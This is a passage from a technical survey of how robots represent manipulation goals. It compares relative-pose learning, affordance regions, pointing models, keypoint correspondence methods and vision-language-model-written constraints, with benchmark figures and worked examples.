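where σ controls how quickly the reward falls off. With s* = 0.20 m and σ = 0.01 m², the reward is about 0.02 for a closed drawer, 0.37 for one that is halfway to the goal and 1 at the goal. The robot therefore gets useful feedback long before the drawer is fully open.

On a real robot, with 20 trials per task, SAGE raised the success rate of the VLA π0.5 from 60% to 85% at putting a stapler in a drawer, from 50% to 80% at putting a bowl in a microwave, and from 60% to 90% at stacking bowls. Bowls have no hinges or slides, so the hinge and slide models can't explain all of the improvement. Part of it may come from another step in SAGE's training, which aligns the VLA's visual features with those of a model trained on 3D geometry.

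### Goals learned as relative poses

People can also show the robot a relation between two objects without naming the objects' parts or axes. The software then learns the pose that one object should have relative to the other.

*TAX-Pose* (Pan, Okorn and colleagues, 2022) takes 3D points from two objects, such as a mug and a rack. For each point on the mug, a neural network predicts where it should end up relative to the rack. Each prediction is a weighted average of the rack's points plus a correction, which allows the target to be in empty space. *TAX-Pose* then finds the single rigid motion that best fits all the predictions.

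The required motion changes when either object moves. If the motion T is correct for the original scene, and the mug then moves by A and the rack by B, the correct motion becomes BTA⁻¹. This undoes the mug's displacement, applies the original motion and then applies the rack's displacement. In some cases, ten real demonstrations were enough for TAX-Pose to work on new objects.

*SE(3)-Equivariant Relational Rearrangement with Neural Descriptor Fields* (Simeonov, Du and colleagues, 2022) attaches a coordinate frame to the relevant part of each object, such as a mug's handle and a rack's peg. The method needs five to ten demonstrations and one hand-marked 3D keypoint. Neural descriptor fields, which match points across shapes, locate the same frames on new objects, and the robot moves one object until the frames line up as they did in the demonstrations. For a pen, a frame at the tip would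 make the goal independent of the pen's length.

Like any target pose, a relative pose fixes details that don't matter, such as the pen's rotation about its long axis. It is also harder to correct than a written constraint. Raising the tip's target from 2 cm to 3 cm above the opening means changing one number in the constraint, but a learned system may need new demonstrations.

### What each description requires

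| System | Input | Goal | What the software needs to know about the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPa | Instruction, images with depth | Relations between vectors and surfaces | The outline and 3D position of each relevant part |
| GeoManip | Instruction, images with depth | Cost functions on parts, for each stage | Clear 3D points on parts that the VLM can name |
| OmniManip | Instruction, images with depth | A distance between points and an angle between directions | A complete mesh and a pose in a canonical frame |
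| ManiSkillFormer | Instruction, images from several cameras | Keypoints and allowed surface normals for each skill | The keypoints and the nearby surface |
| SAGE | Instruction, images | A change in angle or displacement | The type of joint and its axis or direction |
| TAX-Pose | 3D points on both objects, demonstrations | A relative pose | The shapes of similar objects, learned in training |
| Relational descriptor fields | 3D points on both objects, demonstrations, one marked keypoint | An alignment of two local frames | How parts correspond across the category |

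The systems that state goals in the fewest terms also require the most assumptions about the object. OmniManip needs only one point and one direction per object, but both depend on the object's estimated frame. If that frame is tilted by 10°, every direction taken from it is wrong by up to 10°, and points far from its origin are misplaced. By contrast, an error in a single keypoint affects only the terms that use that point.

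A towel has no such frame, because its parts move relative to one another. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents OmniManip from representing deformable objects. Local descriptions are less restrictive, since a robot can still locate a towel's edge and estimate which way the fabric faces there. ManiSkillFormer folded the edge of a cloth to its centre in 11 of 17 trials, compared with 6 of 17 without contracts.

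## Affordance regions: saying where to act

A robot that has to pick up a towel by its edge needs to know where the edge is, and little else about the towel. Many systems give a robot only this kind of information, as an affordance region or a single point in one, sometimes with a direction to move in after contact. A region describes where the robot should start, unlike pose targets and keypoint constraints, which describe how objects should end up.

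For a closed drawer, "the drawer is open by 20 cm" is an outcome that a program can check by measuring, while "pull here", with a point on the handle, is a place to act. The place is easier to give because nobody has to know how the drawer slides or how deep it is. But a robot can pull there and open the drawer by only a centimetre, or pull it out onto the floor.

### A score for every pixel

Mo, Guibas and colleagues (2021), in *Where2Act*, trained neural networks to find places to act on objects with moving parts, such as cabinets, microwaves and kettles. The input is a colour image or a partial 3D scan. At every visible point of the moving parts, the network predicts an actionability score between 0 and 1, a set of possible gripper orientations, and a probability of success for each orientation. If s(p, R) is the predicted probability that orientation R works at point p, the actionability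 score is trained to match the average over 100 proposed orientations:

a(p) = [s(p, R₁) + … + s(p, R₁₀₀)] / 100.

A high score therefore means that most sensible ways of approaching the point should work.

There is a separate network for each of six motions: pushing, pulling, and versions of each in which the gripper moves up or left after contact. Each motion is a fixed program. To pull, for example, the open gripper moves forward, closes, and moves back 0.05 units, with each object scaled to fit in a sphere of radius 1.

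The training labels came from trial and error in a simulator. A gripper without an arm tried random positions and orientations, and the software recorded whether the part moved. Only 1% of random pulls worked, because most of a cabinet's surface has nothing to grip. Once random trials had produced about 10,000 successes for a motion, Mo and colleagues drew half of the later trials from places the network already rated highly. The network's scores depend on the gripper as well as the object, as Gibson thought affordances should. For example, the area around a handle scores poorly for pushing because this gripper would hit the handle.

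Mo and colleagues trained the networks on 586 objects from ten categories and tested them on 187 other objects from the same categories and 199 objects from five new ones, including buckets and safes. In each test, they sampled actions according to the network's scores and counted the successes.

| Motion | Familiar categories | New categories | Random actions, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 28.5% | 14.7% | 6.8% / 3.8% |
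| Pull | 7.5% | 7.9% | 1.1% / 1.6% |

The scores are informative, and for pulling they worked as well on new categories as on familiar ones. But more than nine in ten pulls failed. The sampling procedure sometimes chose lower-rated actions, so a robot that always took the top-rated one might do better. Mo and colleagues also ran the networks on real scans and photographs. The highlighted areas looked sensible, but no robot acted on them.

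The definition of success matters more here than the success rates. A trial counted as a success if the part moved roughly in the intended direction, by at least 0.01 units or half of its full range. For a cabinet that just fits in a sphere 1 m across, 0.01 units is 5 mm. A high score from the network on a drawer handle therefore means that the drawer will move at least slightly.

*Where2Act* is still useful if other software handles the rest. *Sim2Real²* (2023) used it to choose a real arm's first push or pull, which was meant to show how the part moves. The software took the highest-scoring points and the best-rated orientations at each, and tried to plan an arm motion for each candidate in turn until it found a feasible one. The system then used what it had learned from the move to build a physics model of the object, and planned precise movements with it.

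### Contact points from videos of people

Random trials show which parts can move, but not which ones people have a reason to move. In *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics*, Bahl, Mendonca and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model to predict where to act, using first-person videos of people doing tasks such as opening cupboards and drawers.

Their software detects when a hand first touches an object, marks the contact area, and tracks the hand's path over the next frames. It then maps both onto an earlier frame, before the hand reaches the object, correcting for camera movement. That frame, showing an untouched drawer for example, becomes the training input, and the contact area and path become the output to predict. Given a new image, the trained network predicts where a person would touch the object and which way the hand would then move. Bahl and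 colleagues used these predictions on two robots, in four real environments and on more than ten tasks, often as a starting point for further exploration and learning by the robot.

*Where2Act* had already raised two objections to learning from watching others: the robot's body may differ from the one in the video, and the videos may contain too few failures. People rarely film themselves tugging at the flat front of a drawer, so a network trained on their videos gets little evidence that this doesn't work. But the videos do show the direction of motion, which *Where2Act* has to choose from six predefined motions. People may touch the same handle to open or close a drawer, and the path their hands take after contact distinguishes the two actions. The length of that path only reflects how far they happened to move their hands.

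### Value maps written by a language model

*VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) needs no training on contacts. A language model writes a program that builds a map for each instruction. Suppose the instruction is to open the top drawer without hitting a nearby vase. The program calls perception software to locate the handle and the vase, then fills in 3D grids of numbers that cover the workspace. One grid has high values at the handle, where the gripper should go, and another has high penalties around the vase. Further grids can set the gripper's orientation and speed, and whether it is open or closed.

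The software combines the grids, and a planner searches them for a path that leads to high values and avoids high costs. The planner repeats the search as the robot moves, so the path can change if someone shifts the vase. *RoboHarness* (Qu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) summarizes the result as composable value maps that a planner turns into gripper trajectories with both positions and rotations.

These maps can also show where the gripper should move after contact. Once the gripper holds the handle, the program can put the high values 20 cm in front of the closed drawer to mark where the robot should stop. The 20 cm comes from the instruction or the language model's guess, not from the handle's region.

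### Choosing among marked points

In *MOKA* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4V first divides the instruction into subtasks and names the objects that each one needs. Segmentation software outlines these objects, and a program draws numbered points on them and a labelled grid over the scene. GPT-4V then chooses up to three kinds of point for each subtask:

- the grasp point, where the gripper should hold an object
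- the function point, the part of the held object that does the work
- the target point, where the function point should make contact

It also picks grid cells for the gripper to pass through before and after contact. For sweeping crumbs off a table with a brush, the grasp point would be on the brush's handle, the function point on the bristles and the target point at the crumbs. The cells picked for after contact would determine which way the brush pushes the crumbs.

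The function and target points together form a relation, because the goal of bringing one to the other is kPAM's distance condition. The grasp point, however, only marks where to act. Opening a drawer uses a grasp point and the cells after contact, so the last of those cells determines how far the drawer opens.

### Models trained to point

*RoboPoint* (Yuan, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM that answers an instruction such as "find free space to the left of the bowl" with image coordinates, without needing the marks. The training points came largely from synthetic scenes, where every object's position is known and a program can compute correct answers without human labels.

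Later models have overtaken RoboPoint by a wide margin. In Where2Place, a common test, models must point to free space in real photographs, and a point counts as correct if it falls in the right area. *SPARC* (2026) lists 46.8% for RoboPoint, which has 13 billion parameters. *RoboPIN* (2026) lists 67.7% for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters, and 69.5% for Embodied-R1, a pointing model with 3 billion. Scores for the same model can differ between papers. *SPARC* lists 53.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while *RoboPIN* lists 49.6%. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

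The change is larger on RefSpatial, which tests whether models can locate objects and free spots from more complex spatial descriptions. *GroundingPI* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports 16.1% for RoboPoint, 75.5% for its own 4-billion-parameter model of the same name, and 85.9% for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model. On RefSpatial's unseen split, RoboPoint scored 8.4%, GroundingPI 75.3% and Astra 81.9%. GroundingPI was trained on public datasets and on labels proposed by several existing models and checked by software, then refined with reinforcement learning.

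Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models, where ER stands for embodied reasoning, also point. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), which introduced the line, lists pointing and the prediction of grasp points and angles among its abilities. *MolmoPoint* (2026) compares version 1.5 with other models on Point-Bench, a pointing test that includes questions about affordances:

| | Affordance questions | Average over all question types |
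|---|---|---|
| People | 92.3% | 89.1% |
| MolmoPoint-8B | 85.9% | 70.7% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 69.7% | 67.1% |

MolmoPoint is close to people on affordance questions but well behind them overall. Google has since replaced Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 twice. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, show that version 1.5 pointed to a wheelbarrow that wasn't in an image of tools, while version 1.6 correctly did not. This error is serious for a robot because it would send the gripper to whatever was at that point.

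The current version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, came out in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports its spatial abilities through tests of success detection, instrument reading and question answering. It gives no score for pointing, so the figures for version 1.5 may not apply to the new model.

### From an instruction to a grasp

Google's developer guide *Gemini Robotics ER* includes a sample answer for a picture of food and bowls on a table. The model gives each position as two numbers from 0 to 1000, vertical first. The small banana is at (376, 508) and the dark blue bowl is at (673, 580). Suppose the instruction is to put the small banana in the dark blue bowl.

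A program first converts the banana's position to pixels. In an image 640 pixels wide and 480 high, it is 0.508 × 640 ≈ 325 pixels from the left and 0.376 × 480 ≈ 180 from the top. If a depth camera measures 0.80 m at that pixel, and the camera's focal length is 600 pixels, the banana's position relative to the camera's line of sight is

x = (325 − 320) × 0.80 / 600 ≈ 0.007 m,
y = (180 − 240) × 0.80 / 600 = −0.08 m.

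The image centre is at pixel coordinates (320, 240), and negative y means up. The banana is therefore 0.7 cm to the right of the camera's line of sight and 8 cm above it. The program uses the camera's known position to convert this to the robot's coordinates, and does the same for the bowl.

The two points do not determine the rest of the motion. A grasp planner has to turn the gripper so that it closes across the banana rather than along it. The program has to lift the banana high enough to clear the bowl's rim, move it over the bowl's point and open the gripper. It also needs a new image to check whether the banana went in.

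Pointing errors matter more for thin parts. The 0–1000 scale is fine enough, since one step corresponds to less than a millimetre at this distance, but a drawer handle 1 cm thick is only 7.5 pixels thick in the image. A point that misses the handle by a few pixels lands on the drawer front, so the depth reading is also wrong for the handle and the gripper closes on nothing. Google recommends asking several times and averaging the answers when precision matters. This helps if the answers scatter around one handle, but if some are on the left handle of a cabinet and others on the right, the average falls between the two.

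Accurate pointing is only part of a manipulation task. *ABot-ER* (2026), which describes another model for robots, distinguishes pointing accuracy from precise control and from success at physical manipulation. Yu, Fan and colleagues attached the same kind of action network to GroundingPI and several other pretrained models, then trained it on simulated two-armed tasks. With GroundingPI, the robot succeeded in 66.2% of trials when training and testing both included varied scenes, but in only 17.6% when it trained on tidy scenes and was tested on varied ones. The next best model in the harder test reached 14.1%. The action network used GroundingPI's internal features rather than its points, so these results measure the value of pointing only indirectly. They suggest that learning where to act helps a robot learn how to act, but is not a substitute for learning how.

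### What "pull here" leaves open

The methods differ in how much they add to the place of contact. For the drawer, the additions are as follows.

| Method | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *Where2Act* | One of six motions and a gripper orientation | A fixed short stroke |
| Human videos | The predicted path of a hand | The length of that path |
| VoxPoser | From the planner | Set by where the program puts the high values |
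| MOKA | From grid cells before and after contact | Set by the last cell |
| RoboPoint and other pointing models | None from a single point | None from a single point |

A single point on the handle does not specify how far to pull or when to stop. The handle of a fully open drawer is as graspable as that of a closed one, so if the robot's software looks for the region again after each pull, it will find it and pull again. The constraint "open by 20 cm" provides a stopping condition because it is false at first and becomes true once the drawer has opened that far.

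Song and colleagues classify affordances as part of high-level planning and treat action generation separately. Google's system similarly uses ER 2 to plan and monitor the task, while another model, such as a VLA, moves the arm.

ER 2 can supply some of what a point lacks by watching the video, though someone still has to tell it what counts as finished. Hansen and Xu tested whether it could sort video frames into five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete, and it was right 57.4% of the time. It was much better at finding when a particular event happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. Whether that is good enough depends on the task. A drawer moving at 10 cm per second travels almost 10 cm in that time, nearly half of the 20 cm it was supposed to open.

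### A region with a target

Defenders of affordance regions can reply that few systems use a region alone. Adding a direction and a target turns it into a partial goal. Let h be a point on the handle, h₀ its position when the drawer is closed, and u a vector of length one that points straight out of the cabinet. The goal of opening the drawer by 20 cm is

h = h₀ + 0.20u.

This is a keypoint constraint whose keypoint is the point of contact. A direction alone would give only ⟨u, h − h₀⟩ > 0, which is true even if the drawer has moved only a millimetre.

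The reply is correct, but the region becomes a goal only when a target is added, and choosing that target takes knowledge that the region doesn't contain. On a hinged door, for example, the handle can't reach a target straight in front of it. If the handle is 60 cm from the hinge, opening the door by 30° moves it 30 cm outwards and 8 cm sideways. A target 30 cm straight out is about 67 cm from the hinge, which is too far. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that one image may not reveal how a part moves, and that their method doesn't explicitly model the axis.

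RoboHarness combines points with relations more generally. A language model clicks on points in the camera image, and the software tracks them and measures their depth. The model then specifies relations between points on the gripper or a held object and points elsewhere in the scene, such as two points touching, points lying on one line, or two planes being parallel. The software looks for a motion that satisfies these relations.

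Qu and colleagues argue that such relations can specify any pose of a held object relative to another object. Their proof requires two non-parallel lines on one object to coincide with two lines on the other. This determines a single pose only if the lines have directions. Otherwise, rotating the held object by 180 degrees about the line that meets both at right angles reverses each line but leaves it in the same place, so a second pose also satisfies the relations. Defining the lines with ordered points gives them directions and removes the ambiguity.

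RoboHarness was tested on simulated household tasks, with five runs per task and a score from 0 to 1 that includes partial credit. It scored 0.83 at setting mousetraps, compared with 0.51 for the VLA Galaxea G0.5. It scored 0 at canning meat and 0.40 at turning on a radio, where Comet, the runner-up in the benchmark's 2025 competition, scored 1.00. People wrote a separate prompt for each task, so the scores don't measure how well the language model would choose the relations from a bare instruction.

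A target for one point also does not fix the object's orientation, as with the mug on its peg, though this hardly matters for a banana in a bowl.

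## Finding the same point on an object never seen before

The goal of placing the centre of a mug's handle on a peg works for a new mug only if the software can find that point on the new mug. The four main ways of building such software differ mostly in what it learns from: people's labels, several views of one object, 3D shapes, or a large collection of ordinary photographs.

### A detector trained on labelled keypoints

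For kPAM, people marked the keypoints on some shoes and mugs, and a neural network learned to find them on others. Labelling every image separately would have taken too long, so Manuelli and colleagues labelled 3D reconstructions. A camera on the robot's wrist filmed an object from many angles, software merged the images into a 3D model, and a person marked each keypoint once on that model. The arm's joint angles gave the camera's position for every image, so a program could project the marks into all of them. The group labelled 117 scenes, 43 of shoes and 74 of mugs, in under four hours and got more than 100,000 labelled images.

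At run time, segmentation software crops the image to one object. For each keypoint the network then produces two maps. The heatmap assigns each pixel (u, v) a probability g(u, v) that the keypoint is there, and these probabilities add up to 1. The depth map assigns each pixel a predicted depth d(u, v). The keypoint's image position and depth are weighted averages:

u* = Σ u · g(u, v), v* = Σ v · g(u, v), z* = Σ d(u, v) · g(u, v).

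The camera's calibration converts these three numbers into a 3D position. Because the network predicts the depth, a keypoint can be hidden or in mid-air, such as in the hollow of a handle. A depth camera pointed at the hollow would measure the distance to whatever is behind it.

Manuelli and colleagues report that the detections were accurate to about a centimetre. This was accurate enough to hang ordinary mugs, although an error of 0.5 to 1 cm can make a handle miss the peg. If the network's prediction is split between two places, the average falls between them, as it does when a pointing model's answers are split between two handles.

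### Descriptors learned without labels

A new task may need a point that nobody labelled. *Dense Object Nets* (Florence, Manuelli and Tedrake, 2018) avoids the need for labels by training a network to give each pixel a descriptor, a short list of numbers that should stay the same for the same point on the object when the camera or the object moves.

The training signal comes from geometry. As in kPAM, the robot films a stationary object and software reconstructs it in 3D. Two pixels in different images match if they show the same spot on the reconstruction. Let D be the distance between two descriptors. The training penalty is D² for a matching pair and

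max(0, M − D)²

for a non-matching pair, where M is a chosen margin. The first penalty pulls matching descriptors together, and the second pushes the others at least M apart. Training takes about 20 minutes.

To use the network, a person clicks a pixel in a reference image, such as one on a shoe's tongue. The software finds the pixel in the new image whose descriptor is closest to the clicked pixel's. If the distance between the two descriptors is above a set threshold, the software reports no match.

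When Florence and colleagues trained a network on several shoes together, corresponding parts ended up with similar descriptors, even though nothing in the training linked one shoe to another. The robot could then grasp the chosen spot on unseen shoes. Training on six hats was enough for the descriptors to carry over to new hats, including one in a colour absent from training. The descriptors did not carry over between two humanoid toys that looked very different.

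The accuracy figures cover only the easier case of the same object in a new position. In 93% of image pairs, the match was within 104 pixels (13% of the image's diagonal) of the correct point. This is a loose standard, since some of the objects were no more than about 100 pixels across. The method also matches only points visible to the camera, so it can't find the centre of a handle directly.

### Descriptors for points in space

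*Neural Descriptor Fields* (Simeonov, Du and colleagues, 2021) gives descriptors to points in 3D space instead of pixels. Its network learns to predict, from a partial 3D scan of an object, whether a given point is inside or outside the complete object. The complete shapes of simulated mugs, bowls and bottles provide the correct answers, so nobody has to label keypoints.

The prediction itself is not the descriptor. The descriptor f(x | P) of a point x near a scan P consists of the values that all the network's layers compute on the way to the prediction. To tell inside from outside, these layers have to represent where x lies relative to the rim, the handle and so on, and that is roughly what a correspondence needs. Given a reference point x₀ on a scan P₀, the software finds its counterpart on a new scan P by minimizing

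‖f(x₀ | P₀) − f(x | P)‖

over x. The point can be in the hollow of a handle. The network's design also guarantees that turning or moving the object carries the descriptors along with it, so a mug on its side needs no extra training examples if the scan shows the same surfaces.

One point can't fix the orientation of a gripper, so the method also matches whole coordinate frames. It scatters points through the box that encloses the gripper or rack in a demonstration and records their descriptors. It then moves this set of points rigidly around the new object until their descriptors match the recorded ones as closely as possible. A rim grasp transfers to a taller mug if the points are near the rim, but if they are near the base, the gripper can end up too low and hit the mug.

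With ten demonstrations, a simulated robot picked up and hung 88% of unseen upright mugs, compared with 45% when it used Dense Object Nets. With mugs in arbitrary orientations, the figures were 58% and 17%. These results depend on more than matching keypoints, because the Dense Object Nets version fitted a rigid motion to all its keypoints, which Simeonov and colleagues found could fail on a mug of different proportions even if every keypoint was right. Grasping is a fairer test of matching, with success rates of 96% and 91% for upright mugs, and 78% and 35% for mugs in arbitrary orientations.

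The rotation guarantee doesn't cover missing data. A network trained only on upright mugs has never received a scan of a mug's underside, and Simeonov and colleagues attribute the lower scores to such changes in visibility. The network is also limited to the categories it was trained on. *Local Neural Descriptor Fields* (2023) tries to extend the method to new categories by describing local geometry.

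### Features from pretrained vision models

Many recent systems do no training for the matching step and instead use DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on unlabelled photographs, partly by having it produce consistent outputs for different crops of the same picture. DINOv2 divides an image into small patches and computes a descriptor for each. *Object-centric Task Representation and Transfer using Diffused Orientation Fields* (2025) explains that semantically equivalent parts tend to get similar descriptors even when they look different. ReKep also uses DINOv2 descriptors to propose its candidate keypoints.

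The usual measure of similarity between two descriptors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

⟨a, b⟩ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Real descriptors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose someone marks the knob on the left door of a sideboard, and its descriptor is a = (2, 2, 1). The software accepts matches above 0.8. The first new object is a cabinet with one door:

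| Patch | Descriptor | Similarity to a |
|---|---|---|
| Knob | (6, 3, 2) | 20/21 ≈ 0.95 |
| Hinge | (0, 3, 4) | 10/15 ≈ 0.67 |
| Wall | (2, −2, 1) | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |

The knob's score is clearly the highest. The next object is another sideboard, with two doors. Its left knob again has the descriptor (6, 3, 2) and a similarity of 0.952. Its right knob has the descriptor (7, 4, 4) and a similarity of 26/27 ≈ 0.963, so the software picks the right knob, although the left one is correct. Both knobs pass the threshold, and raising it to 0.96 would reject only the correct one. The small gap between the two scores is a better warning, but it doesn't show which knob is correct.

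DINOv2 often confuses the left and right parts of an object. Wang (2026), in *When Position Favors the Wrong Part*, tested it on SPair-71k, a collection of photograph pairs with labelled keypoints. A match counted as correct if its error was less than a tenth of the longer side of the box around the object, which is about 1 cm for a 10 cm mug. DINOv2 got about 57% of matches right. Left-right swaps caused 32% of its errors, so they affected roughly one in seven of all its matches.

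Wang also gave the model an easier choice between two locations, the correct part and its mirror-image counterpart. DINOv2 preferred the correct one 58.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the wrong part was on the same side of the object's box as the reference point, its accuracy fell to 33.6%. The descriptors evidently depend partly on position in the picture, which helps when both objects face the same way but hurts when one is turned round.

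MARCO, which adds trained layers to DINOv2, did far better, with 91.4% overall and 84.6% in the hard cases. It scored only 72.9% on a separate set of animal photographs. SPair-71k consists mostly of animals and vehicles, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how well a robot will do in a kitchen.

### Where matching breaks down

When a mug's handle faces away from the camera, a method that compares pixels can only reject every candidate or choose a wrong one, because no pixel shows the handle. kPAM's detector and neural descriptor fields can infer a hidden point from the rest of the object, but sometimes the visible part is ambiguous. In one kPAM trial, a child-sized mug lay on its side with its handle hidden. The detector, trained only on regular-sized mugs, confused the top with the bottom, and the robot put the mug on the shelf upside down. Manuelli and colleagues suggest predicting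 a confidence for each keypoint, so that the robot can take another picture from a better angle when the confidence is low.

Left and right are confused more often because many objects are nearly symmetrical. *Telling Left from Right* (2023) found that 59.6% of the keypoint pairs in SPair-71k involve parts that have the same meaning but different positions on the object, such as left and right paws. Pretrained features did significantly worse on these pairs. A round plate is an extreme case, since every point on its edge looks the same. *Grounded Task Axes* (2025), in which a robot had to grasp the left side of a plate, added features from the image generator Stable Diffusion to capture more spatial information.

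Two objects of the same kind can cause a similar error. If there are two mugs on the table and the software looks for two handles, both best-scoring pixels may be on one mug, as *On the Generalization Capabilities, Design Choices and Limitations of Keypoint Imitation Learning* (2026) points out. In its experiments this rarely did any harm, because the matches tended to fall on the most prominent object, which happened to be the one the robot had to handle first.

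Matching all the points together prevents some of these mistakes. A rim point and a handle point on different mugs are too far apart to belong to one object, even if each is a good match by itself. In *Knowledge-Driven Imitation Learning* (2025), fitting the keypoints as one template raised the match rate from 11.2% to 59.2%. But a template relies on the parts being arranged similarly on both objects. *Zero-shot Inexact CAD Model Alignment from a Single Image* (2025) describes a failure with a coffee maker whose jug was in the middle, while the reference model's jug was on the left, so no single alignment could fit both the jug and the rest of the machine.

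Two objects with different topologies cannot be matched completely. For example, no continuous one-to-one map takes the surface of a mug with a closed-loop handle to that of a mug whose handle is an open hook. A few keypoints can still correspond, since the open handle also has a centre and the mug can hang from it.

A cup without a handle has no point that corresponds to the handle on another cup, but most matching methods will return a point anyway. kPAM takes a weighted average over a heatmap whose probabilities always add up to 1, so it always produces a position. Minimizing a descriptor distance does too.

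| Method | What people provide | Hidden or mid-air points | If the object has no such point |
|---|---|---|---|
| kPAM's detector | Labels on the training objects | Can predict them | Returns a position anyway |
| Dense Object Nets | One click | Cannot match them directly | Can reject the match with a threshold |
| Neural descriptor fields | A few demonstrations | Can match them | Returns the closest position or pose |
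| DINOv2 matching | One marked point | Cannot match them directly | Returns the most similar patch unless a threshold rejects it |

A threshold works only if the wrong candidates score below it. On a cup without a handle, a decorative ridge might score high enough to be mistaken for one.

### Matching by function

Whether a point on one object has a counterpart on another can depend on the task. The side of a cup without a handle can serve as the counterpart of a mug's handle if the robot only needs somewhere to hold it, but not if the cup has to hang from a peg. Matching by shape or appearance pairs parts that resemble each other, whereas functional correspondence pairs parts that do the same job. *FUNCTO* (2025) makes this distinction for tools and notes that Dense Object Nets and neural descriptor fields match objects within one category.

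Stojanov, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly-Supervised Learning of Dense Functional Correspondences*, define functional correspondence geometrically. To pour from a bottle like a kettle, one would line up the bottle's neck with the kettle's spout and move the bottle along the kettle's path. Two points on these parts correspond if they are close together once the parts are lined up. The tip of the spout therefore corresponds to the mouth of the bottle, and the base of the spout to the base of the neck.

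GPT-4 listed the parts that perform each of 24 functions, and a second VLM, CogVLM, located them in rendered images of 3D models. A small network built on DINOv2's features learned from these labels to give similar descriptors to parts with the same function. This training signal alone would give every point on the spout the same descriptor, so a second one, like that in Dense Object Nets, trains the network to give different points on a part different descriptors.

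The test on real images used mostly pairs from different categories. It measured how often a match fell within 23 pixels of the correct point (about a tenth of the width of a 224-pixel image) and how often it fell within 10 pixels.

| Method | Within 23 pixels | Within 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 17.0% | 4.5% |
| DINOv2 | 40.8% | 15.9% |
| DINOv2, with parts located by CogVLM | 44.0% | 16.9% |
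| Stojanov and colleagues' network | 51.6% | 24.9% |

Training on function clearly helped, but three-quarters of the matches still missed by 10 pixels or more. A robot that has to find the lip of a bottle, not just its neck, would need more accurate matches.

Naming the part can make it easier to find. *POIL* (2026) tested mugs, pans and scissors from viewpoints 30° to 90° away from the demonstration's, and found that locating the functional part by name was less affected by the change than matching visual features alone. The test supplied the correct names, though, and a name such as "knob" doesn't distinguish between two identical knobs.

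Improvised tools are harder, because the useful part may have no name and look like nothing in the demonstration. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) reports that DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, put keypoints in the wrong places on a selfie stick meant for pulling and a toy shoe meant for scooping. A rule based on curvature failed on objects whose curvature varies little, such as a cup. The paper's method, which uses features tied to the tool's physical effect, placed the points better on every object except a crowbar. These comparisons are visual examples and give no error rate.

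A person can drive in a nail with a book, a stone or a shoe, but each tool has to move differently. Even a correct match between a hammer's face and a shoe's heel therefore doesn't give the robot the right swing. *FuncBridge* (2026) addresses this by predicting how keypoints should move through the image and training a second stage to turn those paths into robot actions. It outperformed earlier methods on unseen tools for hitting, sweeping and hooking.

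### The right constraint on the wrong point

The solver receives only coordinates, so it can't detect a bad match. For the child's mug that ended up upside down, the detector had swapped the top and bottom centres, and the solver turned the mug until the line between them pointed up. This brought the alignment error to 0, but the true keypoints would have given an error of 4. For the sideboard, the robot opens the wrong door by exactly the requested angle. For the cup without a handle, the robot moves an imaginary handle centre onto the peg, satisfies ‖h − q‖ = 0, and releases the cup.

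Learned controllers have the same weakness. *AFFORD2ACT* (2025) selects keypoints inside a predicted affordance region and reports 82% success on new categories that share functional parts with the training objects. It fails mainly when the predicted region misses the true contact area or includes something irrelevant, which leads to unstable keypoints and incorrect movements.

Measuring the constraint again after the motion may not reveal the error. If a tracker follows the wrong knob, its measurements will correctly show that this knob has moved, and a detector that swaps a mug's top and bottom once may do so again. Stojanov and colleagues score matches partly by cycle consistency. They match a point to the new image, then match the result back and check whether it returns to where it started. This catches many accidental matches, but it misses a consistent swap, because if the left knob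 matches the right one in both directions, the point still returns to its starting place. Catching that error requires information from outside the match, such as a view of the whole sideboard or a person's answer about which door they meant.

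## Constraints written by vision-language models

In kPAM, people chose the keypoints and wrote the constraints. ReKep (Relational Keypoint Constraints) uses pretrained models for both. In one test task, a teapot and a cup stand on a kitchen counter and the instruction is to pour tea.

### From "pour tea" to numbered points

The system takes one colour image with depth. Segment Anything outlines the objects in it, and DINOv2 computes descriptors for patches across the whole image. Within each outline, the system groups the descriptors into five clusters. Similar patches end up in the same cluster, so the clusters roughly follow the object's parts, such as a teapot's handle, spout and lid. The centre of each cluster becomes a candidate keypoint, and the depth reading gives its 3D position.

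Five candidates per outline crowd the image, so the program merges candidates within 8 cm of each other. It then draws a number from 0 to K − 1 next to each remaining candidate.

Huang and colleagues visually compared several ways of producing candidates. Without the outlines, many candidates landed on the background. DINOv2 separated an object's parts more sharply than two other pretrained models.

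All of this happens before any model reads the instruction, so the candidates are the same whether the robot has to pour the tea or put the teapot away. If no cluster centre falls on the spout, the VLM can't add a point there. It can only choose among the numbered candidates or calculate a position from them, for example by averaging two points on a cup's rim.

### The prompt

GPT-4o receives the numbered image, the instruction and a long general prompt. It has to divide the task into stages and write Python functions for each stage, some for sub-goal constraints and some for path constraints. Each function takes the gripper's position and a K×3 array of the coordinates of the K keypoints. It returns a number, and the constraint holds when that number is zero or less.

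The prompt also requires grasping to be a separate stage, with a single constraint that brings the gripper to a keypoint. Later stages may not refer to the gripper. A keypoint can move only if the robot has grasped its object in an earlier stage. The model should ignore collisions, which the solver handles separately.

The prompt contains no example images, but it does describe a few tasks in words, and one of them is pouring from a teapot:

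| Stage | Must hold at the end | Must hold throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the teapot | Gripper at the handle | Nothing |
| Align it with the cup | Spout 10 cm above the opening | Robot holding the teapot; teapot upright |
| Pour | Spout 5 cm above the opening, and tilted | Spout directly above the opening |

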